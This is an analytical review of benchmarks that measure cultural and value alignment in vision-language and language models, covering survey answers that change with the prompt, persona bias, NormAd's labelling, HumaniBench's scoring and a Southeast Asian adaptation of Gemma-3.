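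### Results from the image-based tests

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has 1,157 items. A model scores each item from −2 (strongly violates) to 2 (strongly supports) on peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. It also marks 12 narrower indicators under each value, such as freedom of assembly. The scores are based on the item's message, so a photograph of a bombed school with a caption condemning the attack would count as supporting peace.

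Three VLMs labelled every item three times, and eight people checked the majority labels. The reviewers changed 15.6% of the labels for the six main values, ranging from 3.9% for democracy to 25.1% for peace. The same eight people later scored 600 items without seeing the models' labels and agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (read like Krippendorff's alpha). But they had already reviewed the whole benchmark and discussed its difficult cases, so newcomers would probably agree less.

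The VLMs that agreed best with the final labels were Doubao-Seed-1.6-V (0.70), GLM-4.5V (0.69) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.65). These three also produced the initial labels, which gives them an advantage. GPT-5 came close at 0.64 and had higher plain accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Pro (72% compared with 65%).

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 3,865 more items labelled the same way. Its agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.60, and to 0.62 when it voted in 14 roles, such as judge and social worker. Training on the text alone raised agreement to 0.58, and training on the images alone to only 0.41. The model therefore seems to have learned about values mostly from the text.

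Scores on the narrower indicators are less informative. Qwen2.5-VL-3B agreed poorly with the labels for the main values (0.24) but scored 0.951 on the indicators, close to the best model's 0.966. Most of the 72 indicators don't apply to any given item, and models apparently get credit for leaving them at zero.

Shi, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,002 questions on subjects from robot planning to privacy. GPT-4V scored above 92% on honesty and harmlessness but just over 60% on helpfulness, partly because it sometimes declined to answer. Some of the helpfulness questions, such as those on driving and reading documents, test ability more than values. Twelve open models scored between 3% and 24% on harmlessness, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The annotators had based the options on real model replies, so the harmful options probably resembled what these models usually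 said. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

On *ValueGround*, six models averaged 72.8% accuracy with written answers and 62.6% with pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Misread pictures explain part of the drop, since models matched both pictures to the right written answers only 86.5% of the time. On the questions where they matched both correctly, accuracy was still 7.7 percentage points lower with pictures on average, though only 1.9 points lower for GPT-5.4 mini. The two highest scorers, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, had helped to plan, edit and check the pictures, which may partly explain their lead.

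*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution* compared models' answers based on pictures with their answers based on a text label such as "a person in a Christian church". Pictures improved agreement with the survey most for religion and socioeconomic status, where the settings are most distinctive. However, the task rewards models for inferring a person's values from the setting, which is questionable. Someone in a church may be a tourist, and a model that assigns the average Christian's values to every visitor is stereotyping, even when it has the average right.

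Tests of a model's own choices avoid this problem. *Value-Spectrum* found that models shared a preference for universalism, differed on other values, and could change their preferences when asked to play a role. *RobotValues* has about 8,000 household images and 59,000 possible actions. In such a scene, a robot might see an elderly woman lifting a heavy pot and either take it from her, which favours safety, or let her carry on, which favours independence. Zhao and colleagues list two related benchmarks, VIVA on decisions about pictured situations and MORALISE on moral alignment. Neither produces graded scores.

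### Survey answers that change with the prompt

Researchers have examined the questionnaire method most closely in language models, using text only. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four possible answers each. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for an answer's number instead of its words. These changes often shifted the models' responses by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

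The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Neighbouring answers on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so a model that changes its answer by one step moves almost three times the spread between countries, while a national average hardly moves when one respondent changes their mind. The instability is still a serious problem for anyone who uses a single model answer to judge which country the model resembles.

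An invented example shows why. Suppose a survey asks how important it is for a family to eat dinner together, from 1 to 10, and the average is 7.2 in Iran and 6.6 in Turkey. A model answers four versions of the question:

| Version | Model's answer | Closer country |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 8 | Iran |
| Friendly tone | 8 | Iran |
| Blunt tone | 6 | Turkey |
| Neutral tone, scale reversed and converted back | 6 | Turkey |

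The answers have a standard deviation of 1.15, almost twice the 0.6-point difference between the countries. Their mean is 7.0, which is slightly closer to Iran because it is 0.1 above the midpoint between the two countries. But with four versions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 points. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 500 versions ((1.96 × 1.15 / 0.1)² ≈ 510), assuming the versions are a fair sample of how people ask.

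Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, calculated a similar ratio for 12 models and ten survey questions:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation when a model answers the same prompt ten times, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 wordings, and σ_models is the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs (42%), and the highest was 5.56.

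The "signal" in this formula is the difference between models, although the researchers call it cultural. If all 12 models had nearly the same values, the ratio would be high even for a model that answered fairly consistently. Adding the two kinds of noise also gives a deliberately high estimate. If each were 0.6 times the signal, adding them would give a ratio of 1.2, while treating them as independent would give 0.85. The 42% therefore doesn't mean that noise exceeds the difference between countries in 42% of cases.

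Their results on a two-dimensional map of countries' values are easier to interpret. All ten models they could place, including those from Chinese developers, fell in the half associated with self-expression. But changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.1. The evidence for a general lean toward self-expression is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any model's exact position.

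Stable answers can also mislead. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, GPT-4o and three other models always answered 10, the maximum, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. A constant 10 may reflect training to give a particular answer to a sensitive question, and it doesn't show how the model would advise a family. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer this question and one on abortion in every wording. Such refusals remove some of the most useful data, because contested questions help most to distinguish countries.

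The answer options in a test can create an apparent preference or hide one. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. It chose "no preference" every time when that option was available, but favoured some countries over others when it was not. They conclude that the forced format produced the ranking. A neutral option might also hide a bias that would affect the model's decisions when it has to choose, so the test format should resemble the intended use.

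### Whose values a persona reproduces

Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country is a common way to steer it. Khan and colleagues did this for 15 countries and measured how far the models' answers were from people's answers. On average, models were 6.1 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries were from one another. Optimising the prompt with examples reduced this to 1.9 times. These ratios probably exaggerate how badly the models did, because the human figures appear to be national averages, while a model gives individual answers. One German's answers might also be further from the German average than the French average is.

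Khan and colleagues also tested whether agreement on a few values predicts agreement on others. They grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then by smaller sets of dimensions. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions barely resembled the grouping based on all six. This happened with human data as well as the models' answers, so the result is mainly a reason not to rely on short questionnaires. For example, a model that matches Iran on individualism may not match it on the other dimensions.

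Even an accurate national average may represent some people much better than others. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re³Culture, a dataset of survey responses and written judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as the cultures differed from each other (0.306 compared with 0.354 on the paper's measure for Schwartz's values).

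Models playing members of these cultures tended to resemble people aged 18 to 44 more than older people. In Singapore, they were closer to Chinese, Malay and Indian participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians, though part of that gap may be because estimates for small groups are less precise. In nearly every culture, the models also matched what participants thought their community valued more closely than what participants themselves valued, so a persona may reproduce people's perceptions of their own country.

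Yao and colleagues then checked whether a person's questionnaire predicted their priorities in concrete situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values the person would put first about 53% of the time, barely better than chance (50%). A language model had converted the situational answers into Schwartz's categories, and any mistakes it made would push the result towards 50%. But priorities also changed with the subject: participants put conformity above self-direction in questions about law and justice, and the reverse in questions about personal life choices.

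People can also give the same answer for different reasons. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, but the first emphasised accuracy and the second emphasised public safety and social order. In a test that records only the answer, they would appear to hold the same values.

### NormAd and the missing rule

A faulty label can make a model's values look worse than they are. In NormAd, which supplied most of the norms for NormViz, a model judges whether behaviour in a story is acceptable and answers yes, no or neither. The prompt gives a specific rule, a country with a general value, or only a country. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) audited NormAd's 2,615 stories and found that "neither" is used unusually, to mean that the rule doesn't apply. The benchmark's developers created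 the 797 "neither" items by pairing a story with a rule from a different group of cultures.

A prompt that gives only a country omits the rule, and the country named is not the one for which the story was written. Seven models recognised 47% of the "neither" items when the prompt included the rule, but only 5% when it gave just the country. Defining "neither" in the prompt raised these figures by 33 and 12 points respectively, but reduced accuracy on the other items.

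Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% when given only the country, and it got every "neither" item wrong. Those items make up 30.5% of the benchmark, so it must have answered about 94% of the others correctly (0.653 / 0.695). Most of its errors came from questions that lacked the necessary information, but readers who saw only the overall score might conclude that the model often misjudges other cultures' etiquette.

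Singh, Pathak and colleagues recommend asking a model separately whether a rule applies and whether the behaviour follows it. This kept the two judgements separate in the two frontier models they tested, but not fully in five small open models, which were more likely to label a rule irrelevant when the behaviour broke it.

### Which faults also appear with images

When ValueGround replaced written answers with pictures, models reversed 22% to 39% of their choices, more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For Brazil, Gemma-3-27B rejected the written statement that a wife's higher income almost certainly causes problems, but chose the picture of a tense couple. Some reversals may be reasonable, because a picture adds details that a written answer lacks. Close survey results explain little of the effect, since the reversal rate was 33% for questions with the most evenly split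 survey answers and 30% for those with the most one-sided answers.

Two other studies suggest the same. The score of Zhao and colleagues' trained model fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when it answered freely instead of in a fixed format. *MultiTrust* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that even irrelevant images could lead models to reveal ideological and cultural biases. None of these experiments compares the changes with differences between countries, so the problem in the dinner example should logically apply to images too, but it has yet to be measured there.

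Some image-based evidence also suggests that a model's results on one value don't generalise to others. Shi, Wang and colleagues found that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness were largely unrelated. A newer version of LAMM, an open model, improved on the first two, but its harmlessness score fell from 18% to 12%. These are general principles, so the results don't show whether agreement with a culture on one value predicts agreement on others.

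The findings about personas come from text. A VLM prompted to answer as an Iranian could favour younger people's values for the same reasons as a language model, and a photograph of someone young might strengthen the effect. In the DIVE experiment, a small model rated images as members of different groups would, but the ratings concerned perceived harm, so they can't settle this. A direct test would compare a VLM's judgements of a set of scenes with those of people of different ages.

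Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has a labelling problem much like NormAd's, because a zero on an indicator can mean either that a value is absent or that the item is neutral about it. For example, a report on a dam that brings electricity but floods a village could get the same zero as a football result. It is unknown how much this affects the scores.

ValueGround has two pairs of pictures for each question, one made with GPT models and one with Gemini models, but its main results average over both. Comparing a model's choices between the two pairs would show how often its answer depends on the illustration, which is one source of noise.

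## Human-centric alignment: lists of principles and regional scores

Value alignment can be measured against a survey or a human rights document, but "human-centric alignment" has no agreed standard, and researchers use the phrase for at least two different measurements. *HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) scores models on principles such as fairness and empathy. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2026) scores them on how well they work in one region without getting worse elsewhere. A model could improve on either measure without improving on the other. For example, learning to recognise a sofreh would probably not raise a VLM's HumaniBench score.

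### HumaniBench's seven principles

Raza and colleagues took their principles from governance documents such as the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. They collected about 1,500 news photographs from April to September 2024 and turned them into roughly 32,000 test items. GPT-4o drafted the captions, labels and questions, and ten experts revised them.

| Principle | What the score records |
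|---|---|
| Fairness | Accuracy on questions about people's age, gender, race, occupation and sport |
| Ethics | How little bias or harmful content an AI judge finds in the answers |
| Understanding | Whether answers stick to what the picture shows, and whether the model can draw a box around a described person |
| Reasoning | Whether an AI judge finds the answers relevant and coherent |
| Language inclusivity | Accuracy in 11 languages |
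| Empathy | An AI judge's rating of captions written in a compassionate style |
| Robustness | Accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures, as a share of accuracy on clean ones |

Some of these proxies are close to the principle, such as testing robustness by blurring a picture and asking the same question again, which is sensible. Fairness is the poorest match, because the score averages accuracy across groups and ignores the gap between them. A model that is right 90% of the time for one group and 50% for another would average 70%, and so get a better fairness score than a model that is right 65% of the time for both.

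The published breakdown also compares questions about race with questions about age. It doesn't compare questions about Black people with questions about White people, so low accuracy on race shows that models are bad at guessing ethnicity, but not that they treat any ethnic group worse. Even the low accuracy needs checking, because in the scene-understanding results 12 of the 15 models score exactly 2 points above their overall accuracy on age, 4 below it on gender and 5 below it on race. Separate measurements of 12 models would be very unlikely to produce identical differences.

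One sample question asks for an athlete's ethnic background, and the sample answer infers African descent from skin tone, hair and a football uniform. Many people would say that a fair model shouldn't guess a stranger's ethnicity at all. The instructions tell models to answer "Uncertain" if the evidence is insufficient, but Raza and colleagues count that answer as wrong, though not as biased. A model that answers this way therefore loses points for fairness but keeps its ethics score.

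The empathy test has only 204 items, and its prompt asks for a warm, compassionate description, so it tests whether a model can write in a requested style. It can't show how the model would respond to someone who doesn't request that style, such as a user who uploads a photograph of a funeral and asks who is standing on the left.

Language inclusivity is similarly narrow. GPT-4o scored 64.6% in English and 59.7% in Persian, but the Persian questions are translations of questions about the same news photographs. Most of the news outlets are North American, including dozens of local CBS and Global News stations, and none is based in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The Persian score therefore gives some indication of how well GPT-4o handles the language, but it doesn't measure the model's knowledge of Iran.

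AI judges produce the scores for ethics, reasoning and empathy, and part of the score for understanding. Raza and colleagues calibrated the judge on human-annotated examples but do not report how often it agreed with the annotators. These scores are provisional because AI judges can match one group of raters much more closely than others, and Raza and colleagues make a similar point.

### Averaging the principles

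The table shows the six highest-ranked models and the lowest-ranked one, all from 2025 or earlier. The last column is a simple average of the other columns.

| Model | Ethics | Reasoning | Empathy | Language | Fairness | Understanding | Robustness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 79.2 | 90.5 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 74.8 | 50.9 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.9 | 78.8 | 89.5 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 57.2 | 74.4 |
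| Phi-4 | 98.2 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 78.6 | 45.7 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.5 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 57.4 | 63.1 | 84.9 | 53.6 | 70.9 |
| Gemma-3 | 94.6 | 67.8 | 79.8 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 73.2 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 94.4 | 68.1 | 66.3 | 55.4 | 59.7 | 80.3 | 60.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek VL2 small | 90.6 | 61.6 | 59.3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 54.8 | 55.7 | 60.0 |

The official ranking averages each model's seven ranks instead of its scores and puts GPT-4o first. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash have the same average rank (19/7 = 2.71), and Gemini has the higher average score. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. On ethics, less than 5 points separate GPT-4o in first place from Gemma-3 in eleventh.

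The scores don't seem to follow the published method, which rescales each measure so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Robustness uses a single measure, so its scores should run from 0 to 100, but they run from 35.1 to 60.6. The order is also puzzling, because Qwen-2.5-7B kept 74.6% of its accuracy on damaged pictures, the second-best result, but ranks only seventh for robustness.

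Even a correctly calculated average implies that a point gained on empathy makes up for a point lost on fairness, which few people would accept for a model that screens job applicants. Raza and colleagues emphasise that no model leads on every principle. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the ranking.

The reported lead of closed models on ethics, reasoning and empathy may partly reflect model size, because none of the 13 open models in the ranking has more than 19 billion parameters. In a separate test of scene understanding, the 32-billion-parameter version of Aya-Vision scored 75.4%, slightly above GPT-4o's 74.8%.

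"Human-centric" can also mean that the pictures contain people. *Human-MME* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way for its 19,945 questions about faces, bodies, actions, intentions and emotions. GPT-4o came 13th of 17 models with 59.0, and Phi-4 came last with 42.9, although they rank first and third on HumaniBench. Part of the reason is that Human-MME questions often require drawing a box around a hand or an eyebrow, and GPT-4o scored only 11.5 on this task. A model could find every left hand at the dinner in Isfahan without knowing what the cloth is for, so a high score on this benchmark is not evidence of alignment in either of the other senses.

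### The regional score and its weight

Cahyawijaya and colleagues want a model to become more relevant to a chosen region while keeping its general ability. They combine the two aims in one number, which they call global-regional parity:

score = (1 − α) × regional performance + α × global performance

They set α to 0.43 for Southeast Asia. A model with 60% regional and 70% global accuracy would score 0.57 × 60 + 0.43 × 70 = 64.3.

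A weighted sum doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its general ability. At this weight, a model that gained 12 points in the region and lost 15 on the global tests would still raise its total by 0.39 points (0.57 × 12 − 0.43 × 15). A limit on how much global performance may fall would fit the stated aim better. The global tests also include Southeast Asian questions, so the region counts for more than 57% of the total.

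The 0.43 comes from the KOF Globalisation Index, which rates countries from 1 to 100. Cahyawijaya and colleagues use its measure of personal contact across borders, which includes international calls, tourism, migration and study abroad. Southeast Asia averaged 43.4 in 2023. The researchers argue that using an external index makes the weight less subjective and lets it change as the world changes.

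Using an outside number as the weight prevents a team from picking whichever weight makes its own model look best. But the index measures how much contact people have with other countries, and a score of 43 on that scale doesn't mean that 43% of a model's value to them lies in its global performance. Someone in Jakarta who never travels may mostly want help with English-language software, while a frequent traveller may mostly ask about food from their own country.

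The method also has some odd consequences. Southeast Asia's figure fell from 46.2 in 2018 to 39.9 in 2021, presumably because the pandemic stopped people from travelling. The method would therefore give regional performance more weight in 2021 simply because fewer tourists came. For North America, α would be 0.79, leaving 21% of the weight for regional performance. Singapore and Laos share one weight despite their very different links to the rest of the world. Asking people in each country what they use a model for, or sampling their requests, would give a more relevant weight.

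### Adapting Gemma-3 to Southeast Asia

In the main experiment, Cahyawijaya and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3, an open VLM with 27 billion parameters, on Southeast Asian pictures and on instructions translated into the region's languages. They then averaged the fine-tuned model's parameters with the original's, giving the fine-tuned version a weight of 10%.

They filtered the training data with UnifiedReward, one of the automatic metrics tested on CulturalFrames. When they checked it on 500 pairs of Southeast Asian images, it gave the higher score to the image people preferred only 44% of the time. Ties may explain part of this low rate, but UnifiedReward is a weak basis for selecting culturally relevant data.

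The table shows accuracy in percent. The regional columns for WorldCuisines and CVQA cover only their Southeast Asian questions.

| Model | SEA-VQA | WorldCuisines, regional | CVQA, regional | Regional average | Global average | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-3 | 41.0 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| Merged (10%) | 61.7 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| Fine-tuned, not merged | 41.9 | 48.6 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 42.1 | 42.2 |

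The merged model beats the original on both averages, so it would score higher whatever the value of α. The regional gain averages 7.5 points across three tests, but 92% of it comes from SEA-VQA (20.7 of 22.5 points). The gains on the other two tests are 0.1 and 1.7 points.

Much of the gain on SEA-VQA probably reflects how the original model answered. The original model scored 0.0% on Laos and 18.9% on Vietnam. If the questions have four options, as CVQA's do, random guessing would score about 25% and would almost never get every Laos question wrong. The original model may therefore have answered in a form the scoring program didn't recognise.

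Other results fit this explanation. Merging in only 5% of the fine-tuned model raised the score for Laos to 66.7%. In Cambodia, the Philippines and Thailand, where the original model already scored above 50%, the 10% merge changed accuracy by +1.6, −4.6 and +0.6 points. Aya-Vision and Qwen3-VL, two models of similar size that the study did not adapt to the region, averaged 60.7% and 58.6% across the eight countries, close to the merged model's 61.1%.

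If the original model's true level on SEA-VQA matched Qwen3-VL's, the gain there would be about 2.5 points, and the regional average would have risen by only about 1.4 points ((2.5 + 0.1 + 1.7) / 3). The repair is still useful, since a model that fails to give a usable answer about Laos can't help anyone there, but it isn't evidence that the model learned much about Lao culture.

The regional average also leaves out much of the region. Cahyawijaya and colleagues define Southeast Asia as 11 countries, but SEA-VQA has no results for Brunei, Myanmar or Timor-Leste. Of the eight languages in the regional CVQA score, four are from Indonesia and two, Chinese and Tamil, are spoken mostly outside the region. Pranav and colleagues found that every model they tested was less accurate for Timor-Leste, Brunei and Laos, so the missing countries are probably among those where adaptation matters most.

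### What native speakers preferred

Native speakers also judged the three models' answers. The table gives the published average ranks, where higher is better.

| Model | Filipino | Indonesian | Thai | Vietnamese | Malay | Regional average | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-3 | 1.69 | 2.15 | 2.17 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 2.09 | 2.54 |
| Merged (10%) | 1.88 | 2.07 | 2.29 | 2.61 | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.42 |
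| Fine-tuned, not merged | 2.75 | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.18 |

The unmerged model had by far the lowest regional accuracy, 14 points below the original, but the highest average regional score from native speakers. This suggests that question-answering accuracy does not measure regional alignment well.

Answer format is again a likely reason. The unmerged model scored below 25% on CVQA in five of the eight regional languages, including 12.5% in Sundanese, and random guessing should do better than that. A program that looks for an option's letter may mark a sensible sentence wrong, whereas a person can read the sentence and judge it.

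But format can't be the only explanation. People rated the unmerged model much lower than the others on the global measure (1.18), so fine-tuning seems to have damaged its general ability too.

The two evaluations also test different things. SEA-VQA, WorldCuisines and CVQA mostly check whether a model knows a fact. One of the two question sets prepared for the human evaluation contains about 1,100 questions that native speakers wrote in their own languages about pictures of local clothing, food, religion and social life. Someone judging the answers may care about natural phrasing and useful detail as well as accuracy. A model fine-tuned on regional languages could improve in phrasing and detail while getting worse at factual questions.

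The differences between the human averages are also small. The unmerged model leads the merged one by only 0.01, and that lead depends on Filipino. Without Filipino, the unmerged model would average 2.10, below the original (2.19) and the merged model (2.31). The published averages have no margins of error, so the reversal may not hold up with more raters. The safest conclusion is that the 14-point drop in accuracy did not produce a comparable drop in native speakers' ratings of the answers.

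### The case for the merged model

Cahyawijaya and colleagues' human evaluation is better evidence of a real regional improvement than the SEA-VQA score, because a missing option letter would not mislead people. Native speakers preferred the merged model to the original in four of the five languages, all except Indonesian. The merged model also has the best combined human score, at 2.31 compared with 2.29 for the original.

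That second result depends on the weight α. The merged model gains 0.13 on the regional measure and loses 0.12 on the global one, so it scores higher overall than the original only if α is below 0.52 (0.13 / 0.25). At the index's world average of 0.56, the original would score higher. The paper also reports that adaptation keeps more than 98% of global performance. This is true of the benchmarks, but the merged model's global human score is only 95% of the original's.

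The results for generated images agree with the regional ratings. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL and merged it with the original at a weight of 25%. On a three-level scale, people's average rating rose from 1.49 to 1.57 for correctness and from 1.68 to 1.77 for naturalness. Both ratings improved for traditions, landmarks and cuisine. In one example, the original model showed nasi lemak, a Malay rice dish, with rice and egg, and the merged model added cucumber, peanuts and anchovies. The gains are modest and the ratings are still low, but because people rated the images, the results do not depend on how a program reads an answer.

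A third experiment adds little, because the combined score of SigLIP2, an embedding model, rose from 25.2 to 28.0, which is barely above guessing on four-option questions.

### When accuracy counts as alignment

Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe their method as improving "regional value alignment", but the three benchmarks cover dishes, objects and customs, and none measures what people in the region think is right or important.

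Accuracy is a fair measure of alignment when people mainly need a correct answer and would agree on what it is. For example, someone who photographs a menu in Vientiane and asks which dish contains peanuts mainly needs the model to be right. Accuracy is a weaker measure when someone asks for help planning a wedding or settling a family argument, because a factually correct answer may still not suit the people involved.

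Even for factual questions, a team should first rule out format errors. *Cultural awareness in AI*, an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, notes that CVQA also has open-ended questions. If the unmerged model did much better on these, its low score would mostly reflect the multiple-choice format.

Harder tests can also give better evidence that a model understands what it sees. *Seeing Culture* (2025) has models choose the right picture from several and then mark the relevant object, using 138 cultural artefacts from seven Southeast Asian countries. *SEA-MU* uses memes, on the grounds that existing cultural benchmarks focus on recalling facts. Explaining a Filipino joke demonstrates more understanding than naming a Filipino dish, but a model that can do both might still give advice that Filipinos don't want.

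That requires comparing accuracy with the judgements of people in the region, across many models and separately for each language. If people consistently preferred the more accurate models, a team could use accuracy instead of collecting more ratings. Three models are too few to establish this, and the benchmarks and the raters rank them differently. For now, the ratings are modest evidence that the merged Gemma-3 is better aligned for speakers of Filipino, Thai, Vietnamese and Malay, and there is no such evidence for speakers of Khmer, Lao or Burmese.
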